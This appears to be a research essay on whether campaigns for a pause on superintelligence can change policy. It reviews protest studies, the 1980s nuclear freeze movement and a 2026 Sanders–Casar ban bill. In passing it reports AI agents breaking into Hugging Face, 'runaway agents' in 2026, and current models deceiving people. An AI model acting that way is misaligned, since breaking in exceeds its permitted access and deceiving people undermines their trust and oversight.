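A few hundred marchers cannot make a company stop training a model, and neither can two-thirds of the public by answering a poll. Someone with the power to write a rule has to respond to them. That usually takes five steps, and each can fail:

1. A campaign or an event gets into the news. Most protests don't, and those that do may get coverage for a broken window or an arrest, with the demand left out.
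2. People who hear the news start to care more about the issue. They may also forget it within a week, or start to care about something close to it, such as data centers.
3. Politicians notice that their voters care. They may never find out, or they may decide that the people who care would not vote for them anyway.
4. Some politicians act, or officials who already wanted a rule use the public mood as cover to propose one. Opponents with better access can still talk them out of it.
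5. Officials or legislators write the rule and get it adopted. They may make it too weak or aim it at the wrong problem, and a president can veto a bill.

If each of the five steps had an even chance of success and the steps were independent, a campaign would succeed about once in 32 attempts. They aren't independent, because a large enough shock can take an issue through several steps at once. The calculation is still a reason to read the research cautiously, since most studies measure only one or two steps, and a strong result on one is weak evidence about the rest.

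### Why groups go public

Polls show legislators what their constituents prefer, but they are a poor guide to how much constituents care. For *Outside Lobbying*, Kollman (1998) interviewed more than ninety interest group leaders and policy makers to find out why groups appeal to the public when they could lobby in private. Kollman concluded that leaders want to show Congress that an issue is salient. Political scientists had thought that groups appealed to the public mainly for internal reasons, such as recruiting members.

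A legislator whose phones ring all week during a campaign can infer that many voters care about the issue, because that level of concern is expensive to fake. A group whose cause interests few people would spend a lot on a campaign and generate few calls to Congress, so it will usually stick to private meetings. Kollman compared groups' activities with opinion polls and found that leaders mostly went public when they believed people already agreed with them, although there were many exceptions.

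By that standard AI campaigners have chosen well, since most Americans tell pollsters that they favor a pause. But a public campaign can also reveal weakness. A legislator who hears that two dozen people came to OpenAI's door may reasonably conclude that few of those who favor a pause care much about it. She learns as little from form emails as from online signatures, because they take seconds to send. Irreplaceable's activity is also harder to interpret because it doesn't disclose its donors, so she can't know how much of that activity would continue without their money.

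Kollman's model treats salience as existing before the lobbying starts, which he acknowledges is unrealistic. The pause groups hope the campaign itself will make people care, an effect the model leaves out.

### Closed institutions or divided leaders?

One theory holds that movements grow when institutions shut them out. People who lose their access put their money and skills into public campaigns, and moderates stop expecting anything from meetings. The usual example is the campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s. A rival theory is that movements do better when those in power are divided, because the losing faction looks for allies outside. In a classic study of 43 American cities in 1968, the political scientist Peter Eisinger found the most protest where city government was partly open. People had less reason to march if the government was fully open, or so closed that they had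 little hope of changing anything.

Both theories can be right, because a movement can grow without changing policy. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) notes that scholars of social movements consider elite allies an important factor in success, perhaps the most important one. A closed White House could therefore help a movement grow but leave it without allies in government to write the policy it wants.

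The AI case fits the theory about closure rather badly, because PauseAI's sign-ups jumped after the alarms of summer and autumn 2026, a year and a half after Trump revoked Biden's order. The theory about divided leaders fits better, since the administration came closest to mandatory testing in May 2026, when its own officials disagreed about the idea.

### What politicians notice in a protest

Wouters and Walgrave tested the third and fourth steps by surveying 269 members of Belgium's parliaments and governments, including ministers and party leaders, between March and May 2015. Each politician watched two fictional television reports, each about a minute long, on a march for clearer and more humane asylum rules. The researchers kept the demand the same but varied the march to test the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that rulers respond to protesters' worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.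 After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how much the protest interested them, how much they agreed with it, and how likely they were to act on it.

| What the report showed | Importance | Agreement | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 marchers instead of about 500 | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| One message instead of several | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Calm instead of broken windows and arrests | +0.03 | +0.38 | +0.12 |
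| More protests planned instead of none | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.16 |

Numbers and unity had statistically reliable effects throughout. Calm behavior reliably affected only agreement, and the effects of commitment were too small to be sure of. The average intention to act was 5.3 for a protest with all four qualities and 4.2 for a protest with none.

Politicians' existing views mattered far more than the qualities of a protest. The predicted agreement was 2.4 for the least sympathetic type of politician and 8.6 for the most sympathetic, so who holds office makes several times as much difference as a well-run march. Still, the researchers found no sign that the left and the right reacted differently to the qualities of a protest, which is encouraging for a movement that needs Republican votes.

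The experiment has limits. The politicians told an interviewer what they intended to do, moments after watching a report they knew was fictional. All of them saw a protest, so the results can be used to rank protests but not to tell whether a small one is better than none. The reports also described turnout as much lower than expected at the small march and much higher than expected at the large one, so surprise may explain some of the effect of size.

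That last point matters for Irreplaceable, whose walkout reached far fewer places than it had recruited for. It might have made a better impression by aiming for fewer. Its mixture of demands is a bigger concern. In the Belgian experiment, the divided marchers called for peace in Syria as well as better asylum rules. The extra demand weakened the protest even though no Belgian politician opposed peace in Syria. Whether asylum seekers marched alone or with Belgian sympathizers and a range of associations made no significant difference. A coalition of nurses, teachers and AI researchers could probably stay broad without weakening its protest if everyone made the same demand.

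Other Belgian research supports parts of this. In *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, Leuschner (2024) gave 1,003 local politicians descriptions of protests that varied in size, peacefulness and how easily someone could act on the demand. Leuschner found that peaceful protests drew the most responsive reactions, while large ones did little beyond influencing what a party puts on its agenda. The two experiments produced different results on whether size or peacefulness matters more, possibly because town councilors have different concerns from national legislators.

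In *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart studied demonstrations in Belgium on 25 issues from 1993 to 2000. Protest affected how much attention an issue received in parliament, government and legislation, though to different degrees and partly through media coverage. But attention doesn't always lead to a law. The US Congress held many hearings on AI in the years after ChatGPT's release without passing a law on frontier models.

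### Rain and the Tea Party

Large protests usually take place where many people already agree with the protesters, so a high vote for their side afterwards is little evidence that the protests changed votes. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rainfall to address this problem. On 15 April 2009, the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people to more than 500 rallies across the United States. Rain kept some people at home. Among counties that were equally likely to have rain that day, those where it rained should have been politically similar to those where it didn't.

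In the November 2010 elections for the House, dry counties cast more Republican votes than rainy ones. The difference was 1.04 percent of the population, and the Democratic vote hardly changed. The researchers' estimates imply that dry weather had raised rally attendance by about 0.083 percent of the population. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of each extra protester:

1.04 / 0.083 ≈ 12.5 Republican votes.

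The effects lasted into 2010. That April, rallies were about twice as large in places where it had not rained on the previous year's rallies. In October, people in these dry districts were six percentage points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly; on average, 12 percent of people did. Their representatives cast about one more conservative vote that year, out of the 24 votes that a conservative group scored, and Democratic incumbents there were nine percentage points more likely to retire.

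The gap between dry and rainy places did not shrink as polls and primaries showed politicians what voters thought. It should have shrunk if the rallies had only informed politicians of opinions that already existed, so Madestam and colleagues think people met at the rallies, formed local groups and went on to persuade their neighbors.

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall on other April days between 1980 and 2008. None of those days produced a combined effect as large, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. The figure of 12 votes is less certain, because it assumes that rain changed votes only by changing the number of protesters. Rain also reduced newspaper coverage of the rallies, and it may have left the people who attended less motivated. The national estimate of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes depends on the same assumption, and the researchers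 warn that, given the statistical uncertainty, the true number could be much smaller.

If 5,000 people joined the October 2026 walkout, even the generous figure of 12.5 votes per protester would mean only 62,500 votes, or an average of about 144 in each of the 435 House districts. Most of those voters would also have had no obvious way to use their votes to influence AI policy. Tea Party supporters could vote Republican, but many people worried about AI trust neither party to handle it. The research on recruitment does apply to AI campaigns. A march of 200 people can be worthwhile if 20 of them start local groups, which attendance figures won't show.

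### Violence in the 1960s

The political scientist Omar Wasow, whose work Stanford Social Innovation Review discusses, compared county votes in the 1964, 1968 and 1972 presidential elections by whether a Black-led protest had taken place within 100 miles in the previous two years. In counties that were at least 90 percent white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points, while protests in which the protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

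Wasow also used rain to study the 137 violent protests in April 1968, the month Martin Luther King was assassinated. Using rainfall in the week after the assassination, he estimated that the violence lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in affected white counties. Rain before the assassination, or later in April when few people were protesting, had no detectable effect on the vote, as expected if the protests caused the loss. The estimated loss was only 1.6 to 1.8 points in an ordinary comparison of counties, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. In simulations that removed the violence and returned about two points to the Democrats in those counties, Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon three times out of four.

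Wasow argues that activists can put an issue on the front page, but their methods influence what the story is about. Nonviolent protest brought coverage of civil rights, especially when the police attacked the marchers, while riots brought coverage of disorder.

The political scientist Ryan Enos warns in the same magazine against applying this directly to the present, because racial tension was near its peak in the 1960s and the destruction was far greater. He and his colleagues also found that local voters voted more liberally on education ballot measures after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, so violence does not always produce a backlash.

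Civil rights marchers in Alabama could also show the country what they were fighting by letting cameras film how the police treated them. Nonviolent AI protesters have no equivalent, because viewers learn nothing about superintelligence when police cite four people for sitting outside Anthropic. The warning about violence applies more easily to AI protests, because news outlets would still cover a firebombing at an executive's house as a crime.

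### Do radicals help moderates?

The radical flank effect is the effect that a movement's more extreme members have on support for its moderates. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff showed people accounts of protests for causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion. People identified less with the cause when the protesters did something harmful or highly disruptive. But in research on the climate and animal rights movements, Willer, Feinberg and Brent Simpson found that radical tactics by one group can increase support for a more moderate group in the same movement, because people identify more with the moderates.

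The two findings are compatible because they concern different groups. Radicals lose support, while moderates look reasonable by comparison. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found evidence of both effects. The researchers gave 485 people in Britain an invented news article about a campaign over sustainable university catering, and 455 people in the United States one about a campaign against fracking. The presence of radicals raised support for the moderates in the British experiment and lowered support for the radicals in the American one.

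Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. But the change was measured over only two weeks, and something else may have made people both follow the news more and support environmentalists more.

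Moderate groups can benefit from radical protests only if people can tell the two apart. In experiments, the article that participants read explains who did what, and most British adults have heard of Friends of the Earth. Few Americans could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, and the similar names make them easier to confuse. Someone who reads that "AI protesters" blocked a door may think less of all the groups. The benefit to moderates is therefore less likely to carry over to AI than the damage to the cause, at least until the moderate groups are better known. None of these experiments measured whether politicians changed their votes.

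### Can an hour of argument change minds about AI?

There is little evidence on persuading people about AI itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

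People estimated, both before and after, the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median rose from 50 to 70 percent. The jump looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 people gave the same answer both times.

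Newcomers changed their estimates the most: of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to conclude much, but a campaigner might wonder whether the argument is most persuasive to the people least able to check it.

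This audience was not representative of the electorate. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate on arrival was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent in a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results, and that half would include anyone who walked out unconvinced. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker and the moderator wrote the paper. The results are reasonable evidence that an hour of discussion can raise the worries of newcomers who are willing to listen, but nobody followed up to check whether those worries lasted.

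The survey also included the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. Ninety-three percent agreed with it before the talk and 96 percent afterwards. The organizers did not ask whether anyone would write to a representative or change their vote. That would have been more useful to know, because plenty of Americans already see a high risk of extinction from AI but hardly any have acted on it.

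### Does policy follow the majority?

A campaign may win public support without changing policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002, comparing what the government did with the preferences of middle-income Americans, high-income Americans, and organized interest groups. After accounting for the preferences of the affluent and the interest groups, they found that average citizens had "little or no independent influence". Even when 80 percent of the public wanted to change the status quo, the change became policy less than half the time.

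Other political scientists have disputed the conclusion about the middle class. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out that people with middle and high incomes agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. When two groups nearly always want the same thing, it is hard to tell statistically which one the government is responding to. On the proposals where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Gilens replies that citizens who win only because richer people agree with them have little power of their own. That is a fair point, but it would not matter to a campaigner whose only aim is to get a policy adopted.

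The replies do less to weaken the findings about interest groups and the status quo, which are the bigger problems for a pause. Congress would have to pass a new law against the opposition of several of the country's richest companies. Wouters and Walgrave, reviewing earlier research, add that policy follows opinion most closely on the issues people care about most. On issues that get little public attention, politicians have much more room to serve special interests. A pause on superintelligence currently has broad support but gets little public attention, so its popularity helps it less than the polls suggest.

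Raising support from 67 to 75 percent would probably achieve less than making a small minority care enough to change their votes. A candidate's two-point lead in a district disappears if one voter in a hundred switches sides. Many politicians also have no settled position on superintelligence yet. Wouters and Walgrave expect protest to have more influence on newer issues than it had on asylum, where Belgian politicians had already made up their minds.

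## What happened when arms control advocates lost the White House in 1981?

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign of the early 1980s is the closest precedent for the campaigns against superintelligence. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981, had opposed every nuclear arms control agreement that earlier presidents had negotiated, and he wanted to complete a large build-up before entering new talks. Arms control advocates had little to gain from briefing his White House, and many put their effort into a public movement far larger than any there has been about AI. They never won a freeze, and historians still disagree about whether they pushed Reagan into negotiating.

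### A proposal simple enough for a town meeting

In 1979 several American peace groups were asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons unilaterally. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop. She published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, her plan for the next four years was to win over peace organizations, then the big interest groups, then middle America, before entering electoral politics.

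The campaign began before its supporters lost the White House, as did the Future of Life Institute's open letters. Jimmy Carter was still president when the Call came out. In a 1987 interview that Digital Commonwealth summarizes, Forsberg traced the campaign's origins to the failure of SALT II, a treaty with Moscow that the Senate never ratified. But Reagan helped the campaign grow. The political scientist David Meyer argues in his dissertation, *Nuclear-freeze movement in the United States, 1979-1984*, that military spending, careless talk about nuclear war and the breakdown of arms control took nuclear policy outside the existing consensus, which left room for a movement.

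The freeze was first tested in November 1980, when supporters in western Massachusetts put it on the ballot earlier than Forsberg's colleagues wanted. It won in 59 of 62 towns. The historian Henry Maar writes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that 30 of the 33 communities Reagan carried in the area that day also voted for the freeze. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it. A month later, people in 650 communities attended talks, vigils and films about nuclear war during Ground Zero Week, organized by Roger Molander, who had worked on the National Security Council staff under three presidents.

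The rally in New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982 drew nearly a million people according to Wittner, or 750,000 to a million according to the International Disarmament Institute.

Ten states voted on a freeze that autumn, Wisconsin in September and the other nine in November. It passed in every state except Arizona. (Maar counts eight approvals in nine states because he leaves out Wisconsin.) The District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties also voted, and all but three approved it. Peace Policy, a University of Notre Dame publication, puts the total vote at more than 18 million, with 60 percent in favor.

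That was a clear win, but narrower than the polls had suggested. Wittner reports that polls in 1982 and 1983 found average support for the freeze of about 72 percent, close to the 67 percent Verasight found for a pause on AI. In California, where the administration and its allies campaigned hard against the freeze, it passed by only 52 to 48. Support for an AI pause will probably fall too once opponents spend money campaigning against it.

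### What happened in Congress

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a nuclear freeze resolution in March 1982. The House passed a version in May 1983. By then it was non-binding and left the US and Soviet governments to decide "when and how" to freeze, which disappointed many activists who had worked for it. The Republican Senate rejected a freeze later that year.

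Soon after the House vote, Congress authorized money for the MX, a new land-based missile with ten warheads. Some representatives supported both the popular resolution and the new missile. Maar thinks the campaign lost its message by relying on politicians who used its slogan without sharing its commitment.

The White House had meanwhile organized against the freeze. Robert McFarlane, then deputy national security adviser, chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies, and sent them around the country to speak against it. Advisers suggested using the issue of abortion to divide Catholic bishops from the rest of the movement. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped instigate the campaign, though an FBI report found that Moscow did not control it.

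Reagan's most effective answer was the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield he proposed in March 1983, while the House was debating the nuclear freeze. Nobody knew how to build one, but the proposal let him tell frightened voters that he had his own plan to protect them. The White House accord on AI of September 2026 could serve a similar purpose at much lower cost, since it also responds to public fear without accepting the campaigners' demand.

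The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a defining issue, and Reagan won in a landslide. News coverage of the movement had already dropped sharply after 1983. The movement had held national attention for less than two years, and Irreplaceable's plan for an AI law needs that attention for more than three.

### Trading votes for the MX

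Some members of Congress used the public mood to bargain with Reagan. In December 1982 he summoned 76 congressmen to the White House before a House vote on producing the MX missile. Time's *Dense Pack Gets Blasted* describes Norman Dicks, a Washington State Democrat, helping to round up votes against it. Reagan lost the vote and then needed support from moderates, who wanted arms control in return.

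In 1983, a commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, gave both sides something by recommending the MX missile along with a small single-warhead missile and a new approach to arms control. The small missile was meant to make war less likely, because an enemy gains much less by striking first at a missile with one warhead than at one with ten. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* complained that June that the commission had put arms control goals ahead of military needs.

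The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that a group of senators then asked Reagan to revise his position in the strategic arms talks and to propose a "build-down", in which each country would remove two old warheads for every new one. The 50 MX missiles that the United States eventually deployed could carry 500 warheads, so under this rule it would have had to retire 1,000 others, for a net cut of 500. A freeze would have blocked the 500 new warheads but left the 1,000 old ones in place. The build-down would therefore have produced a smaller but more modern arsenal, which is why the Pentagon could accept it.

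By September 1983 Reagan had endorsed the build-down concept, according to a letter to Scowcroft in the files of the Reagan Library (2024), though it is unclear how much the endorsement meant. In June his arms control director, Kenneth Adelman, had told the Senate that the administration would give up the MX only if the Soviet Union gave up its medium and heavy missiles. Senator William Cohen, a leader of the moderates, called this impractical, according to a press clipping from the Reagan Library (2024). In December the Soviet Union left the talks after new American missiles arrived in Western Europe, and the build-down never became a treaty.

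Thomas O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker of the House, thought his colleagues were being fooled. Reagan "will say anything to win on the MX," he said in 1984, according to a report in Papers Past. In March 1985 the Senate voted 55 to 45 for 21 more missiles, and the House also approved them. Dicks voted for the money this time too. Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, supported the purchase, although fellow Democrats said he had promised them he would vote against it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). A Pentagon official told the same newspaper (1985) that Aspin had taken part in almost all of the Pentagon's strategy sessions on the missile.

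The opponents who refused to trade may have achieved more than the traders, who changed what the United States was willing to propose. The Air Force had planned 200 MX missiles in bases that could survive an attack but ended up with 50 in existing, vulnerable silos. Zwart (2012) lists many causes, including rivalry between the military services and competition for money, but singles out the struggle between the administration and the missile's opponents in Congress. Both groups had leverage because Reagan needed votes he could not count on. The freeze movement was one reason those votes were uncertain. Another was that some members thought the MX was expensive and badly based.

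### Why did Reagan begin to negotiate?

Wittner makes the strongest claim for the movement's influence. In April 1982, shortly after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Wittner also credits Western activists with influencing Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. Gorbachev met many of them and said his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements.

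Knopf (2018), a political scientist, makes a more limited case in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, and the dates support it better. Knopf concludes that the freeze movement forced the administration to begin talks with the Soviets earlier than it had intended and to speed up work on its own proposals. The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control*, written while the movement was spreading, had predicted much the same. In May 1982, a month before the Central Park rally, Reagan announced that he would negotiate a treaty on strategic weapons. But Knopf finds that protesters have little influence on the details once serious negotiations begin.

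Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, also tested the link statistically across the Cold War and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks. The freeze therefore looks less like an exception. It is still hard to separate the effect of protest from that of the dangers that cause it, since those dangers can also make a president want to talk.

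In *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, Jon Peterson (2011) thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit. The build-up continued, and the movement had lost its strength before Reagan's second term, when the big negotiations took place. Peterson reads White House memos as showing that officials treated the freeze as a threat to Reagan's re-election and worked harder to limit the political damage than to reduce warheads. Reagan also had his own reasons to dislike nuclear weapons. In 1945, as an actor, he had belonged to a group that wanted to abolish them.

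These points weaken Wittner's account more than Knopf's. Even if Reagan opened talks to protect his re-election, he did open them, and Peterson himself describes the missile shield as partly a response to the freeze. Knopf also cites some evidence that the movement drew out Reagan's latent antinuclear feelings, in which case his own views and public pressure worked together.

Others credit Reagan's military build-up. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," George H. W. Bush claimed in 1992, as quoted in Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. Gorbachev and two of his senior colleagues denied that American military power had intimidated them. The Soviet response before Gorbachev also fits this theory poorly. According to History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?*, Moscow answered the build-up with more missiles of its own.

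Gorbachev's part is harder to dispute, because the major agreements all came after he took power. One of them shows how public pressure and a willing Soviet leader both contributed. In 1981, under pressure from European protesters, Reagan offered to cancel the new missiles for Western Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. Peterson writes that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind this "zero option", expected Moscow to refuse and wanted the propaganda victory. Six years later Gorbachev accepted essentially the same terms in a treaty.

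Some of these assessments may be biased. Knopf took part in the movement as a student, and Peterson complains that former members wrote much of its history. Meyer, who has studied the freeze since the 1980s, admits in Politics Outdoors' *The anniversary of the Berlin Wall's fall* (2019) that he had to choose between stressing the movement's successes, which were restraint and the revival of arms control, and its failures, since nuclear deterrence and large armies survived. He chose the successes after watching Germans hammer at the wall. The evidence best supports a narrower conclusion, that the movement probably brought talks forward and made Reagan's language less alarming but did not stop the build-up. Without Gorbachev, its efforts might not have led to a treaty.

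### How AI differs

Reagan needed money from Congress to buy MX missiles, so opponents had a new chance to block them every year, and moderates could trade their votes for concessions. Frontier AI companies mostly use private money and can continue if Congress does nothing. Campaigners therefore need to pass a law, whereas MX opponents often needed only to defeat a spending request. Data center permits and government contracts give legislators some leverage, but neither lets them vote directly on a training run.

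Warheads and nuclear tests were also easier to monitor than AI development would be. Forsberg's Call described the freeze as "verifiable", and although Reagan's allies disputed this, satellites could photograph missile silos and instruments could detect underground explosions. AI inspectors would have to check what chips were doing as well as count them. Better algorithms would also let developers do the same work with fewer chips, whereas a missile force can grow only by adding missiles.

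After the destruction of two cities in 1945, Americans already knew that nuclear weapons existed and could kill them. Reagan did not dispute the danger, but he disagreed about the remedy. Campaigners against superintelligence have to argue first that it is possible and then that people could lose control of it. The runaway agents of 2026 make the second argument easier, but they don't give voters anything like the memory of Hiroshima. Even a familiar danger doesn't always decide an election. Nearly 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, in November 1983, and Reagan won reelection a year later.

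Finally, the nuclear freeze needed agreement from only one foreign government, the Soviet Union's, which controlled its whole arsenal. A pause on AI would have to bind several American companies as well as China, and eventually any other country that acquired enough chips. Forsberg could argue that the two superpowers were roughly equal and that a freeze would keep them so, though Reagan replied that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. An AI freeze today would lock in an American lead, which should make it easier to defend in Washington but would give Beijing a good reason to refuse.

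## What has changed in politics since, and did the campaigns cause it?

The campaign against superintelligence now has a bill in Congress, as the nuclear freeze movement had a resolution in 1982. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Six weeks after he introduced the bill, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. By then the heads of several AI companies were also asking for slower AI development.

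All of this came after the October 2025 statement, so campaigners can plausibly claim some credit. But most of it also came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which might have changed the politics of AI without any campaign.

### What Sanders and Casar would ban

Sanders and Casar's legislation would bar anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that meets either of two criteria. The first, quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is that the AI "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The second is that it is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

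The first definition is looser than the usual one because it uses "most" instead of "essentially all". It also doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with. A model that beats an average adult at most mental work is far easier to build than one that beats the best specialist in every field, and a company's survival could depend on which standard a court applied.

Three weeks earlier, the wording had been even looser. The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that Sanders and Casar published with their announcement covered systems that "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks, and even systems that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The early wording could have made Astra illegal as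 soon as it was released, whereas OpenAI could at least argue that the later wording doesn't cover it.

The second definition is based on danger rather than intelligence, and resembles Tegmark's idea that regulators should list the harms they want to prevent. A system that could design a pathogen and plan its release might meet this definition even if it were mediocre at everything else. Prosecutors would still have to prove what a system could do, ideally without a dangerous demonstration.

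The bill would only pause less advanced systems, and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause covers any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, set the threshold ten times higher. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. Under this bill, a company that deployed an advanced system without going through the government's testing program would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

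| Proposal | Training operations | What happens above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | The company reports to the government |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | 10^26 | The company needs government testing before it deploys the system |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | 10^25 | Development stops until a new department has set rules |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | 10^24 | Training is illegal |

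DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, the downloadable models that had already exceeded the proposed treaty's limit, would fall just under the limit in the Sanders bill.

The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release.

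Nobody knows how long that would take, but two years seems realistic for a new department and a full set of rules, given that Biden's Commerce Department failed to finish a single reporting rule in almost fifteen months. Algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, it would fall tenfold in about 2.1 years, and a company could then stay just under the limit and still train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today.

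A president who disliked the pause could also influence its length, since he would choose the department's leaders. If he quickly appointed people who favored weak rules, the pause might end within months. He could not defeat the law by refusing to fill the posts, because the pause would then continue.

Sanders and Casar also target what they call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these traits, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference is large because current models can already deceive people, so a strict ban on deception would apply to products already on sale.

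Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution and the loss of their charter. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid, and a definition that depends on the phrase "most domains" would be open to that challenge. The threshold for the pause is much less open to it, because a developer can count operations.

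### Permanent or conditional?

The signatories of the October 2025 statement wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agreed it would be safe and the public accepted it. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and put conditions only on the pause. Ending the pause would require a department to exist and publish rules, but it wouldn't require a scientific consensus.

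Any later Congress could repeal Sanders and Casar's "permanent" ban. Repeal would take a majority of elected legislators and normally the president's signature, which is roughly the public buy-in that the statement required. But the ban drops the statement's scientific condition, so a future Congress could lift it because voters wanted the economic benefits, even if the safety problem were still unsolved.

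A permanent ban also has fewer likely supporters. More than half of the 64 percent in the Future of Life Institute's poll would allow superhuman AI once it was safe, so they have a reason to hesitate over the bill. The permanent ban avoids Dean Ball's complaint about a prohibition "until proven safe", but the pause on everything above 10^25 operations is open to the same complaint.

The bill is weakest on foreign competition. Its sponsors want the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad, and to use export controls to hinder countries that try to build it. The American pause would begin whether or not these measures were in place. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without such agreements. He replied that no other industry gets to regulate itself according to its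 own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against voluntary promises, but it doesn't answer the worry about China. If a Chinese company could catch up in about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the United States would probably lose its lead during the pause, before the department had finished its rules.

Some people whose jobs the pause would affect support the bill anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and from a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the present course will most likely end in catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

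### A Democratic Congress and a president with a veto

Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the bill's sponsors said Democrats should make the ban a top priority if they retook Congress. Democrats retook it, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs.

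A majority is enough to pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
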